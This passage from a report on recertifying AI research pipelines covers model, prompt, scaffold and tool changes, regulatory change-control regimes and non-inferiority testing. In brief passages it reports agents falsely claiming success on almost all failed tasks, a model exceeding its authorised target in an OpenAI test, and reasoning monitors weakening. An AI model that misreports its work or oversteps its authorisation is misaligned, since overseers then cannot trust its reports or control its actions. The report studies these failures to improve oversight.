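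A minor upgrade is not clearly safer than a major one. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues at Apple, 2024) found more negative flips when the new model improved performance less. But Cacioli found more changed questions in the larger of the two upgrades. Neither study tested frontier models on long tasks, where the rates could be higher or lower.

Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, tested how model updates affect the detection of toxic text. They ran four prompts on five of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models, released over 18 months, and treated each pair of models as a possible upgrade. Overall, 10.9% of classifications went from right to wrong. In a set of 174 GitHub discussions, 90% of these regressions were on toxic discussions, although only 42.5% of the discussions were toxic. Regressions were also disproportionately common where the toxicity was severe,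 concerned politics or targeted code. In nearly two thirds of the regressions, the model had given the same answer in all 20 repeats, so random variation between runs is unlikely to explain most of them.

Ma and colleagues propose testing an upgrade on slices, which are groups of related cases, and failing it if the score on any slice drops by more than a set threshold. They chose slices because single cases flip so often that a rule against any flip would block almost every upgrade, while the total score hides losses like those on toxic discussions. For a research pipeline, the obvious slices are fields, methods and types of data. Ma and colleagues relied on labels that other researchers had already attached to the discussions, whereas *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to form slices automatically.

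An upgrade can also weaken a safeguard that the certificate names. For example, a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning becomes less useful when a new model writes down less of its reasoning. Other safeguards may improve. In an OpenAI test, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without production safeguards, went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases, and the newer GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

### Prompt sensitivity in older and newer models

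Changing a prompt's wording used to have very large effects. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a gap of 45 percentage points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, an open model from 2023. It also cites a study of 20 models in which paraphrasing the prompts changed the models' ranking.

Newer reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, seem much less sensitive to prompt wording on questions with short answers. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight such models 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. One prompt just asked for the answer, another described an expert tutor and a step-by-step method, and a third demanded a single letter. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%. Statistical tests showed that each model's scores were equivalent across prompts to within two points for GPT-5 and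 Claude Opus 4. *ReasonIF* (2025) likewise found no significant difference between two wordings for three reasoning models.

Ku's result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that answers nearly everything correctly has little room to vary. The two smallest models, which scored around 60%, showed no significant differences between prompts either, but Ku could not establish that the prompts produced equivalent scores. Newer models may also be sensitive to the requested output format, the way a conversation divides into turns, and the tools available, according to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026).

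Research tasks often leave more room for choice than exam questions do. *When Stability Fails* (2026) gave several models the same data on gene activity and asked them to rank the top 20 genes from a set of borderline candidates. Switching between two prompts with similar meanings barely changed the list for some models but replaced almost every gene for others. This happened even when each prompt gave a very stable list from run to run, so an A/A test would not have revealed the problem. To find out how much the wording matters, a certifier has to test paraphrases of the prompt as well as repeats.

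A prompt edit can lower quality even if it was tested before release. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code, its coding agent, to limit text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words. InfoQ (2026) reports that weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions. Broader tests during a later investigation showed a 3% drop in quality for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction after four days. A drop of about that size is easy to miss. If the invented pipeline ran once on each of its 200 tasks before and after such an edit, a three-point drop would be only one and a half standard errors.

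### Scaffolds and the memory of earlier steps

The clearest measurement of a scaffold's effect comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which models must learn how unfamiliar games work by playing them. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness.

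The harnesses differ in what the model keeps from earlier steps. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work. Achieving the higher score also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none. That was 34 points above its score in the Standard harness at maximum effort. Similarly, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining reasoning and turning on compaction tripled the scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

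ARC-AGI-3 is probably close to the worst case, because a player who forgets what earlier moves revealed has to discover it again. A pipeline that sends the model one self-contained question at a time should be much less sensitive to a change in what the model can remember. But agents that spend two days on one problem, like those of Chen and colleagues, also depend heavily on what they can recall.

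People can easily attribute a scaffold's effect to a model. TNW says that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. A certifier would make the same mistake by testing a new model in an updated scaffold and comparing the result with the score on the old certificate.

An operator can also accidentally erase a model's earlier reasoning without changing the model itself. On 26 March 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code to clear the model's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that a bug instead cleared it on every turn for the rest of the session, which made Claude "seem forgetful and repetitive". Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

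A scaffold's default settings can also change. The Decoder reports that on 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because some users faced very long waits. Internal tests had shown only slightly worse results on most tasks. Users soon complained that the agent seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. Operators can avoid this problem by setting such values explicitly.

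### Tools that change without an error message

A tool that accepts an outdated request and does something else is more dangerous than a broken tool, which usually produces an error that the agent or the operator can notice. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents cope with such changes, using a purpose-built calendar, task list and mail client, each in two versions that differed in one detail. The calendar's field for participants, for example, was "attendees" in one version and "guests" in the other. If an agent used the wrong name, the service accepted the request, ignored the field and stored an event without participants.

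Six models attempted the tasks. Some had no earlier experience of the tool, some had already completed a similar task on the current version, and some had completed one on the other version. The models could always find the documentation with one search, but in part of the experiment it gave only the permitted range of a value and left out its meaning.

| Documentation | No experience | Experience of the current version | Experience of the other version |
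|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | 63% | 100% | 23% |
| Complete | 88–100% | 100% | 26–49% |

Agents with outdated experience repeated their earlier request. They searched the documentation before acting in at most 6% of runs, and about half of them failed even when they were shown the tool's current definition with the new field name. When the documentation was complete, the agent reported that it had done the task in 347 of the 348 failed runs. A monitor that reads only the agent's own reports would miss nearly all of these failures.

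This matters for pipelines that carry notes from one study to the next. If the certifier tests a changed tool with an empty memory, the agents mostly succeed, like the inexperienced agents in the experiment. The pipeline in daily use, with its memory of the old tool, may still fail most of the time. The test should therefore start from a copy of the pipeline's actual memory. A history written by the testers is a poor substitute. Xu and colleagues found that a single checking step in such a history removed most of the problem, because the agents copied the check too.

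Telling the agents about the update barely helped. Having them read back the stored result after each change worked, but it more than doubled the number of model calls.

The experiment used simple office tasks, and its changes were deliberately silent. More capable research agents may check more often. But real services do behave this way. Xu and colleagues cite a test in which four of five production services ignored an unknown parameter without reporting an error. They also found that priority 1 is the highest in some interfaces of the task manager Todoist and the lowest in others. They cite *MCPEvol-Bench*, which modified 123 real tool servers and found that agents succeeded less often afterwards. In *SKILL.nb*, which they also cite, agents that reused remembered workflows lost 11 to 14 points when a web interface changed.

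A change to a library or data source could also alter a scientific result unnoticed. Python's standard function for the day of the week returns 0 for Monday, while JavaScript's returns 0 for Sunday. If a data source switched from one convention to the other, an analysis of hospital admissions by weekday would run without an error but assign every admission to the wrong day. New library versions pose a further risk when an agent writes its own code. Xu and colleagues note that models tend to use outdated functions and have difficulty writing for a specified version. The effect of rebuilding a search index would be even harder to notice, because the results would have the right form and might only be missing a relevant paper.

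### Why testing each change alone can mislead

The effect of one change often depends on the others. Ma and colleagues' toxicity study shows this for models and prompts. The table gives the accuracy of three successive OpenAI models from 2023 on 1,000 online comments, with four different prompts.

| Prompt | March model | June model | September model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short instruction before the text | 76.7% | 67.1% | 68.8% |
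| Short instruction after the text | 74.3% | 74.5% | 51.8% |
| Detailed description of toxicity | 91.5% | 92.8% | 73.3% |
| Short instruction with two examples | 73.3% | 77.4% | 82.0% |

Suppose that an operator uses the March model with the detailed prompt, and plans to move to the September model and the prompt with examples. Tested alone, the new model lowers accuracy from 91.5% to 73.3%. The new prompt, tested alone on the old model, also lowers it to 73.3%. Adding the two losses of 18.2 points predicts an accuracy of 55.1% after both changes, but the measured accuracy is 82.0%. The difference of 26.9 points is the interaction between the changes:

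interaction = (both changes) − (new model only) − (new prompt only) + (neither change)

The exact size of this interaction deserves limited weight. Only 41 of the 1,000 comments were toxic, so a program that always answered "non-toxic" would score 95.9%, higher than every entry in the table. The figures mainly show how often each combination labelled a non-toxic comment as toxic.

A prompt can fit one model so closely that it works less well on the next. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in Tursio, a search tool for company databases. Tursio's prompts passed every regression test with GPT-4-32k, 98% with GPT-4.1 and 97.3% with GPT-4.5-preview. GPT-4.1 followed instructions more literally and inferred fewer unstated steps. If a question mentioned "last three months", for example, it left out a sorting step that the old prompt had not explicitly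 requested. With rewritten prompts, GPT-4.1 passed all the tests.

Neither of Tursio's comparisons is quite fair. The developers had refined the old prompts until the old model passed every test, so a new model could only match that score or fall below it. They then revised the prompts in response to the new model's failures, which favours the new model on the same tests. Measuring how well the new model works with the revised prompts would require tasks that weren't used in the revision.

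Old prompts sometimes carry over well. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a question-answering service for customer support. They tried 11 other models with the existing prompt, adding formatting examples for one of them. Six gave more correct answers than the old model on both test sets. Two others could not reliably produce the XML format the software needed, which a test of answer quality alone would not have revealed.

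Casey and colleagues then tried five adapted prompts on one of the replacement models, and none was clearly better on both test sets. A prompt from an automatic optimiser gained 8 points on the company's questions but nothing on a public set, and it made the model decline to answer more often. The replacement models may have been strong enough to hide some harm caused by the old prompt. Still, the result suggests that an operator should try the old prompt first and treat any rewritten prompt as another change to test.

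Harmful combinations can also be hard to trace. Anthropic says the word limit in Claude Code hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes". The word limit, the memory bug and the lower reasoning effort affected different groups of users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic's internal tests did not reproduce the problems at first.

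The certifier should therefore test the exact combination that will go into use. Testing the changes separately is still useful for finding the cause if that combination fails, but the number of possible tests grows quickly. If the model, prompt, scaffold and tools all change at once, there are 16 combinations of old and new parts, and only one of them will go into use.

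## Rules that decide how much retesting a change needs

Testing the exact combination that will be used costs about the same whether the operator has corrected a spelling mistake or replaced the model. Operators would put off small repairs if a certifier demanded the full test every time, but if they could decide for themselves how much to retest, the certificate could soon cover a pipeline that nobody had tested. Regulators of drugs, medical devices, AI products and banks have each adopted a different rule for this problem, although the drug and bank rules exclude generative AI.

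### Keeping the configuration fixed

Drug makers that supply the European Union follow rules called good manufacturing practice, or GMP. In July 2025, European regulators published *Annex 22*, a draft addition to these rules that covers AI. Inspectors at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) wrote it with PIC/S, an international body of medicines inspectorates.

Under clause 10.1, a manufacturer must put a tested model, the computer system around it and the whole process it assists under change control before using them. It must document every change to any of these, evaluate whether the model needs retesting, and fully justify any decision not to retest. Clause 10.2 also requires configuration control, with effective measures to detect unauthorised changes.

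Clause 10.1 would suit a research pipeline fairly well because it covers prompts, scaffold and human steps as well as the model. It also makes retesting the default without requiring it for every corrected typo.

The draft covers only models that do not learn during use and that always give identical outputs for identical inputs. Under the draft, manufacturers should not use other models in critical applications, which are those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Serving a large language model deterministically would not make it acceptable for these applications, because the draft also excludes large language models by name. Manufacturers may use them in less critical work if qualified staff take responsibility for the outputs.

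A fixed configuration is simple to inspect, and nobody has to predict what a change will do. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, calls validation a claim about continuity between the tested system and the one in use. With a fixed configuration, an inspector can check that claim by comparing version numbers.

Drapeau nonetheless thinks that several of the draft's clauses would be hard to apply to a hosted language model:

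- The manufacturer cannot freeze a model that its provider controls.
- It cannot show that its test cases were absent from training data it has never seen, although the draft requires test data to be independent.
- The probabilities a model assigns to its words do not measure whether a statement is true, so the draft's confidence thresholds would not work as intended.
- Clause 4.3 requires a model to do at least as well as the process it replaces, and most organisations have never measured the error rate of their human processes.

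Clause 4.3 is less of a problem for revalidation because the process being replaced is the old configuration, which the certifier has already measured. The other difficulties apply fully to research pipelines.

Drapeau also points out that drug makers have always validated things that vary, including biological assays and people. To test a sterile filling line, staff fill containers with growth medium instead of the drug and carry out all their usual tasks in the real room, so the room and the staff pass or fail together. By analogy, Drapeau would qualify a particular person to use a particular version of a system for a particular task, and reassess if any of these changed. A pipeline's certificate would then have to specify the qualifications of any people who choose its questions or screen its drafts.

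The European Commission opened the draft to consultation until October 2025. According to EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, the responses suggested support for allowing generative AI. EMA therefore held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 about guardrails and other controls that might make this acceptable. EMA asked experts how guardrails can stay effective when the underlying model is updated, and how manufacturers can track changes made by cloud suppliers. It also asked whether generative AI should be kept out of some critical decisions regardless of the controls.

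The exclusion is still a draft position. Drapeau reports that no final text had appeared by 11 August 2026 and that EMA's inspectors aim to deliver one to the Commission in the last quarter of the year.

### Approving changes in advance

In the United States, the maker of a medical device must generally file a new submission with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A December 2022 law created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The maker submits the plan with the device and, if the FDA authorises both, can later make the listed changes without another submission. The current guidance for AI devices is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025).

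Brown and Szewczyk (2025) summarise the plan's three parts in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. The table's right-hand column shows how the operator of the invented pipeline might write a plan for new model snapshots.

| Part | What a device maker includes | What the pipeline's operator might include |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Specific, limited changes that tests can verify; how often they happen and whether they are automatic | Replace the research model with a later snapshot from the same family, at most once a quarter, and change nothing else |
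| Modification protocol | Data, retraining methods, tests with acceptance criteria, and update procedures with monitoring and rollback criteria | Run both versions on the 200 reference tasks from a copy of the current memory; apply limits on losses, overall and in each field; keep the old snapshot available |
| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination, and how the protocol controls the risks | New errors may cluster in one field, graders may misjudge an unfamiliar style, and monitors may have less written reasoning to read |

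In a webinar on the previous edition, the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), officials described a hypothetical imaging system that highlights possible cancers. Its plan allowed the maker to retrain the model for speed, as long as accuracy did not fall below a set level. The retrained version processed images 20% faster with statistically equivalent accuracy, so the maker could release it. A new dosing regimen for the imaging drug was not in the plan, so it needed a new submission.

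A plan cannot extend a device beyond its intended use. In Brown and Szewczyk's example, the maker of a patient monitor may retrain the model to reduce false alarms but may not add a new kind of prediction. FDA officials also recommend limiting the number of changes in a plan.

Makers have to follow the plan exactly. In the December 2024 edition of its guidance, the FDA warned that deviating from a plan would generally make a device "adulterated and misbranded", and that it could seize the device or seek an injunction. Deciding not to make a planned change is not a deviation.

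The main advantage for a research pipeline is that the operator and the certifier agree on the test and the pass mark before anyone sees the new version's results. The certifier also does most of the work once, so a routine update doesn't have to wait for a new review.

It is less clear whether a plan can describe a model that does not exist yet. The FDA's approach assumes that the maker trains the model and can specify which parts may change and what data it will use. Someone running a pipeline on a hosted model usually doesn't know either of these things about the next snapshot.

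The closest FDA example is a tool that examines skin lesions through a smartphone camera. The maker may extend it to additional phones that meet a minimum camera specification, without naming them in the plan. This works because a camera's specification is a good predictor of the images it will produce. No published specification of a language model predicts nearly as well how often the model's research findings will hold.

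The operator can still describe the successor's role and limits, such as the same provider, the same tools and no new permissions. Everything else depends on the test. The impact assessment is the weakest part, since a new model may fail in ways nobody has thought to list. An assessment written before agents were known to go beyond their authorised targets, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in OpenAI's test, might have omitted that risk.

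A reasonable compromise is to pre-authorise later snapshots from the same model family but not models from other families. A later snapshot may change as many answers as a model from another family would, but it is more likely to work with existing prompts and tools, so the list of risks is more likely to remain complete.

### Retesting only after a substantial change

Under the EU AI Act of 2024, certain high-risk AI systems must undergo a conformity assessment before they go on the market. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or modifies its intended purpose. For systems that keep learning in use, Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider determined and documented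 in advance. This exemption resembles the FDA's plan.

The Act will rarely apply directly to research pipelines, because it exempts AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, and The National Law Review reports that the duties for high-risk systems now start in December 2027 and August 2028. Article 96 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying the Act's substantial-modification provisions, which may settle some of the difficulties below.

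The definition is an attractive model for a private certificate because it concentrates testing on changes that matter. The part about purpose is especially useful because nobody needs an experiment to apply it. If the operator of the invented pipeline started using it to set drug doses, the certificate for computational studies would not cover that use, even if every component stayed the same.

The part about compliance is circular when applied to a language model. To find out whether a change has affected the success rate, the certifier has to run the test that the rule was supposed to help avoid. Engineers can often predict the effect of a thicker cable from the design, but they are much worse at predicting the effect of a new sentence in a prompt, as Anthropic found with its word limit for Claude Code.

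The operator also has an incentive to call a change insubstantial. A certifier can reduce both problems by listing the kinds of change it will treat as substantial unless a test shows otherwise.

### Allowing any configuration that keeps passing

A pure performance standard would let the operator change anything as long as the pipeline still passed its tests. None of the regulators discussed here sets such a standard, but US bank supervisors come closest.

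Banks use statistical models for tasks such as estimating losses on loans. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and a third bank regulator replaced guidance from 2011 with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. Under the new guidance, the timing and extent of validation depend on what a model is for, how much the bank relies on it and how often it changes. There is no fixed list of changes that trigger validation. Banks compare a model's outputs with what later happened, and consider adjusting or rebuilding the model if errors exceed their own thresholds. They generally validate a model before its first use.

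The guidance is not binding, and it excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced plans for a request for information on banks' use of such systems. American Banker complained that the guidance leaves bankers to sort out many concerns about AI, particularly agentic AI.

A performance standard lets operators adopt better models quickly and can reveal the effects of changes they never noticed. It works best when correct answers are cheap to obtain. A lender eventually learns whether a borrower repaid, but the operator of a research pipeline has to pay a team to repeat the study to check a result.

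Testing is therefore likely to be infrequent. If the invented pipeline produces ten findings a week and the certifier tests it every 13 weeks, a harmful change made just after a test could affect about 130 findings before the next test.

The tests also cover only what their designers included, so a pipeline could keep its score after losing a safeguard that the tests never checked. An operator who tries enough configurations will eventually pass with a bad one by luck.

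### Confirming an old method or validating a new one

Under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, a laboratory that adopts a standard method only has to verify it, by showing that the laboratory can achieve the required performance with its own staff and equipment. If the laboratory develops or modifies a method, it must validate it by showing that the method suits its intended use. If it later changes a validated method, it must determine the effect of the change and validate the method again if the original validation no longer holds.

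"Confirmation" is a clearer name here for what laboratories call verification, since verification can also mean checking a single result. A short confirmation test should be enough when an operator restores an earlier certified configuration or installs the same pipeline on a second machine. Changing what the pipeline does calls for validation. Confirmation is weaker evidence for a hosted model because the operator cannot inspect its weights.

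### Tiers for the invented pipeline

A workable scheme can combine these rules. It can take from Annex 22 the duty to record every change and justify any decision not to retest, and from the FDA the practice of agreeing on tests in advance. The AI Act's condition about purpose sets an outer limit. For each change, the certifier could ask four questions in order:

1. Does it alter the intended use or the standard? If so, the pipeline needs a new certificate.
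2. Does it alter a grader, monitor or other safeguard? If so, someone has to test that component separately, because a faulty grader can give a bad pipeline a good score.
3. Can it affect what the model reads, does or remembers, or how the analysis runs? If not, a record of the change is enough.
4. Does an approved plan describe it? If so, the operator can follow the plan. Otherwise the certifier sets the test.

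The table applies this scheme to the invented pipeline. The independent tester did not develop the change but may work for the operator. A full comparison means running the old and new versions on all 200 reference tasks.

| Change | Tier | Required test | Approver | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typo in a prompt | Minor | A second person reads the edit; 20-task check | Operator | Restore the old text |
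| Library patch | Minor | Rerun stored analyses with both versions and compare the numbers; 20-task check | Operator | Restore the saved software environment |
| New tool | Moderate | Run all reference tasks that might use the tool, from a copy of the current memory; review its permissions | Independent tester | Disable the tool and restore the earlier memory |
| New grader model | Moderate | Both graders score the same stored reports; experts judge the disagreements and a sample of the rest | Certifier | Restore the old grader and rescore recent work |
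| Scaffold rewrite | Major | Full comparison, with the same model in both versions | Certifier | Restore the old code and memory |
| New snapshot, same family | Major, pre-authorised | Full comparison, with results for each field; test of the monitors | Independent tester, who sends the results to the certifier | Return to the old snapshot while the provider still offers it |
| New model family | New certificate | Full comparison; an outside team also reruns new studies; new risk assessment | Certifier | Keep the old pipeline available during a trial period |

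The 20-task check is only meant to find serious breakage. Suppose the operator draws 20 reference tasks at random and investigates if the pipeline gets 14 or fewer right. A pipeline that still succeeds 90% of the time would trigger a false alarm in about one check in 90. The check would detect a fall to 60% almost nine times in ten, but it would miss a fall to 80% about four times in five, so it cannot replace a full comparison.

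Rerunning stored analyses works well for a library patch because it needs no new model calls. A patch that changes a default setting in a regression function, for example, may change the estimates from old studies. Any difference in a headline finding should move the patch to a higher tier. The 20-task check is still necessary because agents will write new code for the patched library.

A correction counts as a typo fix only if it leaves the meaning unchanged. Adding a missing "not" to an instruction can reverse what the model does, and a new limit on answer length is a new instruction. Both belong in the same tier of retesting as a scaffold rewrite, even if they change only a few characters.

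If a change fails its test, the operator should either drop it or revise it and submit the revised version to a more demanding test. Repeating the same test until the change passes would defeat the purpose of testing.

### Bundled and emergency changes

The certifier should test changes that will go live together as a group, at the highest tier assigned to any of them. Two moderate changes that affect the same step should count as a major change, since they may interact. The FDA similarly expects an impact assessment to cover all planned changes together.

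If the operator bundles six major changes over a quarter, one full comparison can replace six. But useful repairs have to wait, and a failed test does not show which change caused the failure. The operator may then have to undo all six or test them in smaller groups.

An operator might also split a large change into several small ones to stay in a lower tier. The certifier can prevent this by adding up all changes since the last full test and comparing the pipeline with the originally certified version. Otherwise, small approved losses could add up unnoticed. The FDA's impact assessments use the unmodified device as the baseline for the same reason. However, Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024), a transcript of the earlier edition, shows that the FDA does not plan to review the adequacy of changes again if the maker followed the plan. A certifier of research pipelines should be more cautious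 and test the combined effect of the changes at renewal.

If a library has a security hole or a provider withdraws a model early, there may be no time for the normal procedure. Under the Federal Reserve's guidance, a bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validation is complete, but it should tell the people affected about the model's limitations and consider restricting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

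The safest response for a research pipeline is usually to restore an earlier certified configuration. If that is impossible, the operator could make the change at once, notify the certifier the same day and label every finding produced after it. The certifier would set a deadline for the missing test, perhaps two weeks.

During that time, someone should check each finding before anyone relies on it. Similarly, under Annex 22, human operators advised by a model may have to review every output if the manufacturer has tested the model less. At ten findings a week, two weeks of checks would mean repeating 20 studies, a tenth of the number in the original test.

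### Who may approve a change

The person who made a change should not be the only one to approve it. The Federal Reserve uses the term "effective challenge" for critical review by people who have the expertise to find faults, enough independence to be objective and enough influence to get things changed. An independent tester who cannot stop a release lacks that influence.

Under the PIC/S draft, staff who have seen the test data should not help train the model. If an organisation is too small to separate these roles, someone who has seen the data may work on the model only with a colleague who has not. A small research group could apply the same rule to prompts, since a developer who knows the reference tasks can unintentionally tailor a prompt to them.

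A program can apply the pass mark for minor changes, much as the monitor in Chen and colleagues' system approves edits to code. A named person should still be responsible for the decision. Drapeau describes an April 2026 FDA warning letter to a drug manufacturer that had used AI-generated specifications and production records without adequate review by its quality unit. The manufacturer remained responsible for those documents.

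### When a certificate is provisional, suspended or withdrawn

A certificate also needs rules for when its evidence is incomplete or turns out to be wrong. The states below are a proposal for the invented pipeline.

| State | Typical cause | What happens to new findings | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | The configuration in use has passed every required test | People may rely on them within the stated use | Expiry, or a move to another state |
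| Provisional | The operator made an emergency change and the test is not finished | Someone checks each one first | A pass restores the certificate; a failure or missed deadline suspends it |
| Suspended | The configuration in use failed a test, or there are signs of an unannounced change | The operator releases none under the certificate | A successful rollback or a passed full test |
| Withdrawn | The original evidence was unsound, or the operator deliberately avoided change control | The operator releases none under the certificate | Only a new certificate |

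If the operator tests a new snapshot before using it and the snapshot fails, the old configuration stays in use and its certificate stays valid. If such a failure invalidated the certificate, operators would have a reason to avoid testing new versions.

The certifier also has to decide what happens to existing findings. If a bad change went live on 1 March, findings from before that date keep their certificate, and the operator should warn anyone using findings from after it. If nobody knows when the problem began, the warning has to cover every finding since the last test the pipeline passed. If the original test was unsound, for example because the reference answers had leaked into the prompts, every finding under the certificate is affected.

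Rollback works only if the operator has prepared for it. The FDA expects a device maker to set rollback criteria in its plan before the update. For the invented pipeline, the criteria might be a failed 20-task check or confirmed errors in two findings from the same week. The operator also needs a saved copy of the prompts, code, software environment and memory. Restoring the code but keeping the new memory could leave the old agents with notes about tools they no longer have.

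After a rollback, the restored pipeline should be tested to confirm that it performs as it did before, because outside services may have changed in the meantime and the old configuration may no longer work. With a hosted model, rollback is possible only until the provider retires the old snapshot. An operator who switches to a new model on the day the old one retires cannot roll back if the new one fails, so the full comparison has to be finished well before that date.

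## Testing whether the changed pipeline still meets the standard

Even a full comparison of the old and new versions may be too small to detect a real difference in their success rates, so the lack of a significant difference is not enough reason to release the new version.

Suppose the old and new pipelines each attempt 50 tasks, and the true success rate falls from 90% to 80%. If the two sets of results are independent, the standard error of the difference is √((0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2)/50), or about 7 percentage points. A two-sided test at the 5% level finds a significant difference only if the observed gap is at least 1.96 standard errors, or about 14 points. The true gap is 10 points, so the test misses it about 70% of the time. If a change is approved whenever the test finds no significant difference, an operator who wants approval has an incentive to run fewer tasks.

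### Non-inferiority tests

A non-inferiority test removes this incentive. The certifier sets a non-inferiority margin, which is the largest drop in performance it will accept. The test assumes that the new version is worse by at least that margin, and the version passes only if the data make this implausible. Testing on few cases now makes it harder to pass. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) describes this approach for comparing two prediction models on the same data when the newer one has some other advantage, such as a lower cost.

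If both versions run once on the same n tasks, the certifier needs only two counts. Let b be the number of negative flips (right to wrong) and c the number of positive flips. The estimated loss and its standard error are

d = (b − c)/n

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n

The new version passes if d + 1.645 × SE is below the margin. With the factor 1.645, a version that is worse by the full margin has about a 5% chance of passing.

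In the invented example, the score fell from 180 to 176 out of 200. Suppose both versions ran on the same tasks, with ten negative flips and six positive ones. The estimated loss and its standard error are both 2 points, and the upper limit on the loss is 5.3 points. The new version does not pass if the margin is 5 points, because the upper limit exceeds it.

McNemar's test, the usual test for a difference, would give a more reassuring result. It uses only the 16 tasks whose outcomes changed. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as ten to six would occur about 45% of the time, so the operator could truthfully report no significant difference. The new version would have passed if it had scored 178, with nine negative flips and seven positive ones, because the upper limit would then have been 4.3 points.

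### Choosing the margin

No formula gives the right margin, but the standard limits it. The hypothetical pipeline succeeds about 90% of the time and its certificate requires 85%, so a margin above 5 points would make little sense because it would allow a success rate below the standard. The certifier can also estimate how many more wrong findings a margin would allow. At ten findings a week, a loss of 5 points means about 26 more wrong findings a year. That may be acceptable if researchers only use the findings to choose follow-up studies, but even 2 points may be too many if each wrong finding starts an expensive experiment.

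A provider's retirement date is a poor reason to widen the margin, because it makes the change urgent without making wrong findings less harmful.

The certifier has to fix the margin before anyone sees the results, because a small adjustment can change the verdict. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) tests compressed versions of code-writing models on 542 tasks. It uses a margin of 3 points, which it acknowledges was chosen after seeing the data. After correction for multiple comparisons, the p-values for two model sizes were 0.051, just above the usual limit of 0.05, so a slightly wider margin would have let both pass.

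Passing the comparison does not quite establish that the pipeline meets its standard, because the old version's true success rate is also uncertain. The original test gave a lower bound of 86% for that rate. If the true rate was 86% and the new version's rate is almost 5 percentage points lower, the pipeline now succeeds only about 81% of the time.

The certifier could instead test the new version directly against the 85% standard, as in the original certification. But a pipeline whose true rate is 90% would fail that test about one time in three on 200 fresh studies, and would need about 280 studies to have an 80% chance of passing. A reasonable compromise is to use the comparison for most changes and repeat the direct test for a new model family and whenever the certificate is due for renewal.

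### How many tasks a comparison needs

For a non-inferiority test of two equally good versions, the approximate number of tasks is

n = (z₁₋α + z₁₋β)² × V/Δ²

where Δ is the margin, α the accepted chance of passing a version that is worse by the full margin, and 1 − β the chance of passing one that is just as good as the old version, called the power. With α = 5% and 80% power, the two z values are 1.645 and 0.842, and the square of their sum is 6.18.

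V depends on whether the two versions run on the same tasks. If each version runs on its own set, V is the sum of p(1 − p) for the two versions. When both succeed on 90% of tasks, that is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, and a 5-point margin requires 6.18 × 0.18/0.05², or 446 tasks per version. If both versions run on the same tasks, V is the share of tasks on which their outcomes differ. Given the invented pipeline's variation within tasks, the expected share is 8%, and the same margin requires only 198 tasks.

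| Margin | Separate tasks, per version | Same tasks, 8% of outcomes differ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 112 | 50 |
| 5 points | 446 | 198 |
| 3 points | 1,237 | 550 |
| 2 points | 2,783 | 1,237 |

The 200 reference tasks are therefore just enough for a 5-point margin. Halving the margin would require four times as many. The figure of 50 tasks in the first row is a rough estimate at best, because only about four outcomes would differ and the formula assumes a larger number.

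Pairing works because tasks that are hard for both versions cancel out. If one version's success on a task did not help predict the other's, their outcomes would differ on 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%, of the tasks. V would again be 0.18, and the test would need 446 tasks. This would happen if every task were equally hard and success were purely random.

Real models usually fail many of the same tasks. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares 40 pairs of language models and finds that an unpaired test typically needs 2.15 times as many tasks as a paired one, with a range of 1.33 to 5.39. The invented pipeline's ratio of 2.25 is close to the typical value, but the ratio for research tasks might well be near the lower end of the range, since long runs have more opportunities to go wrong by chance.

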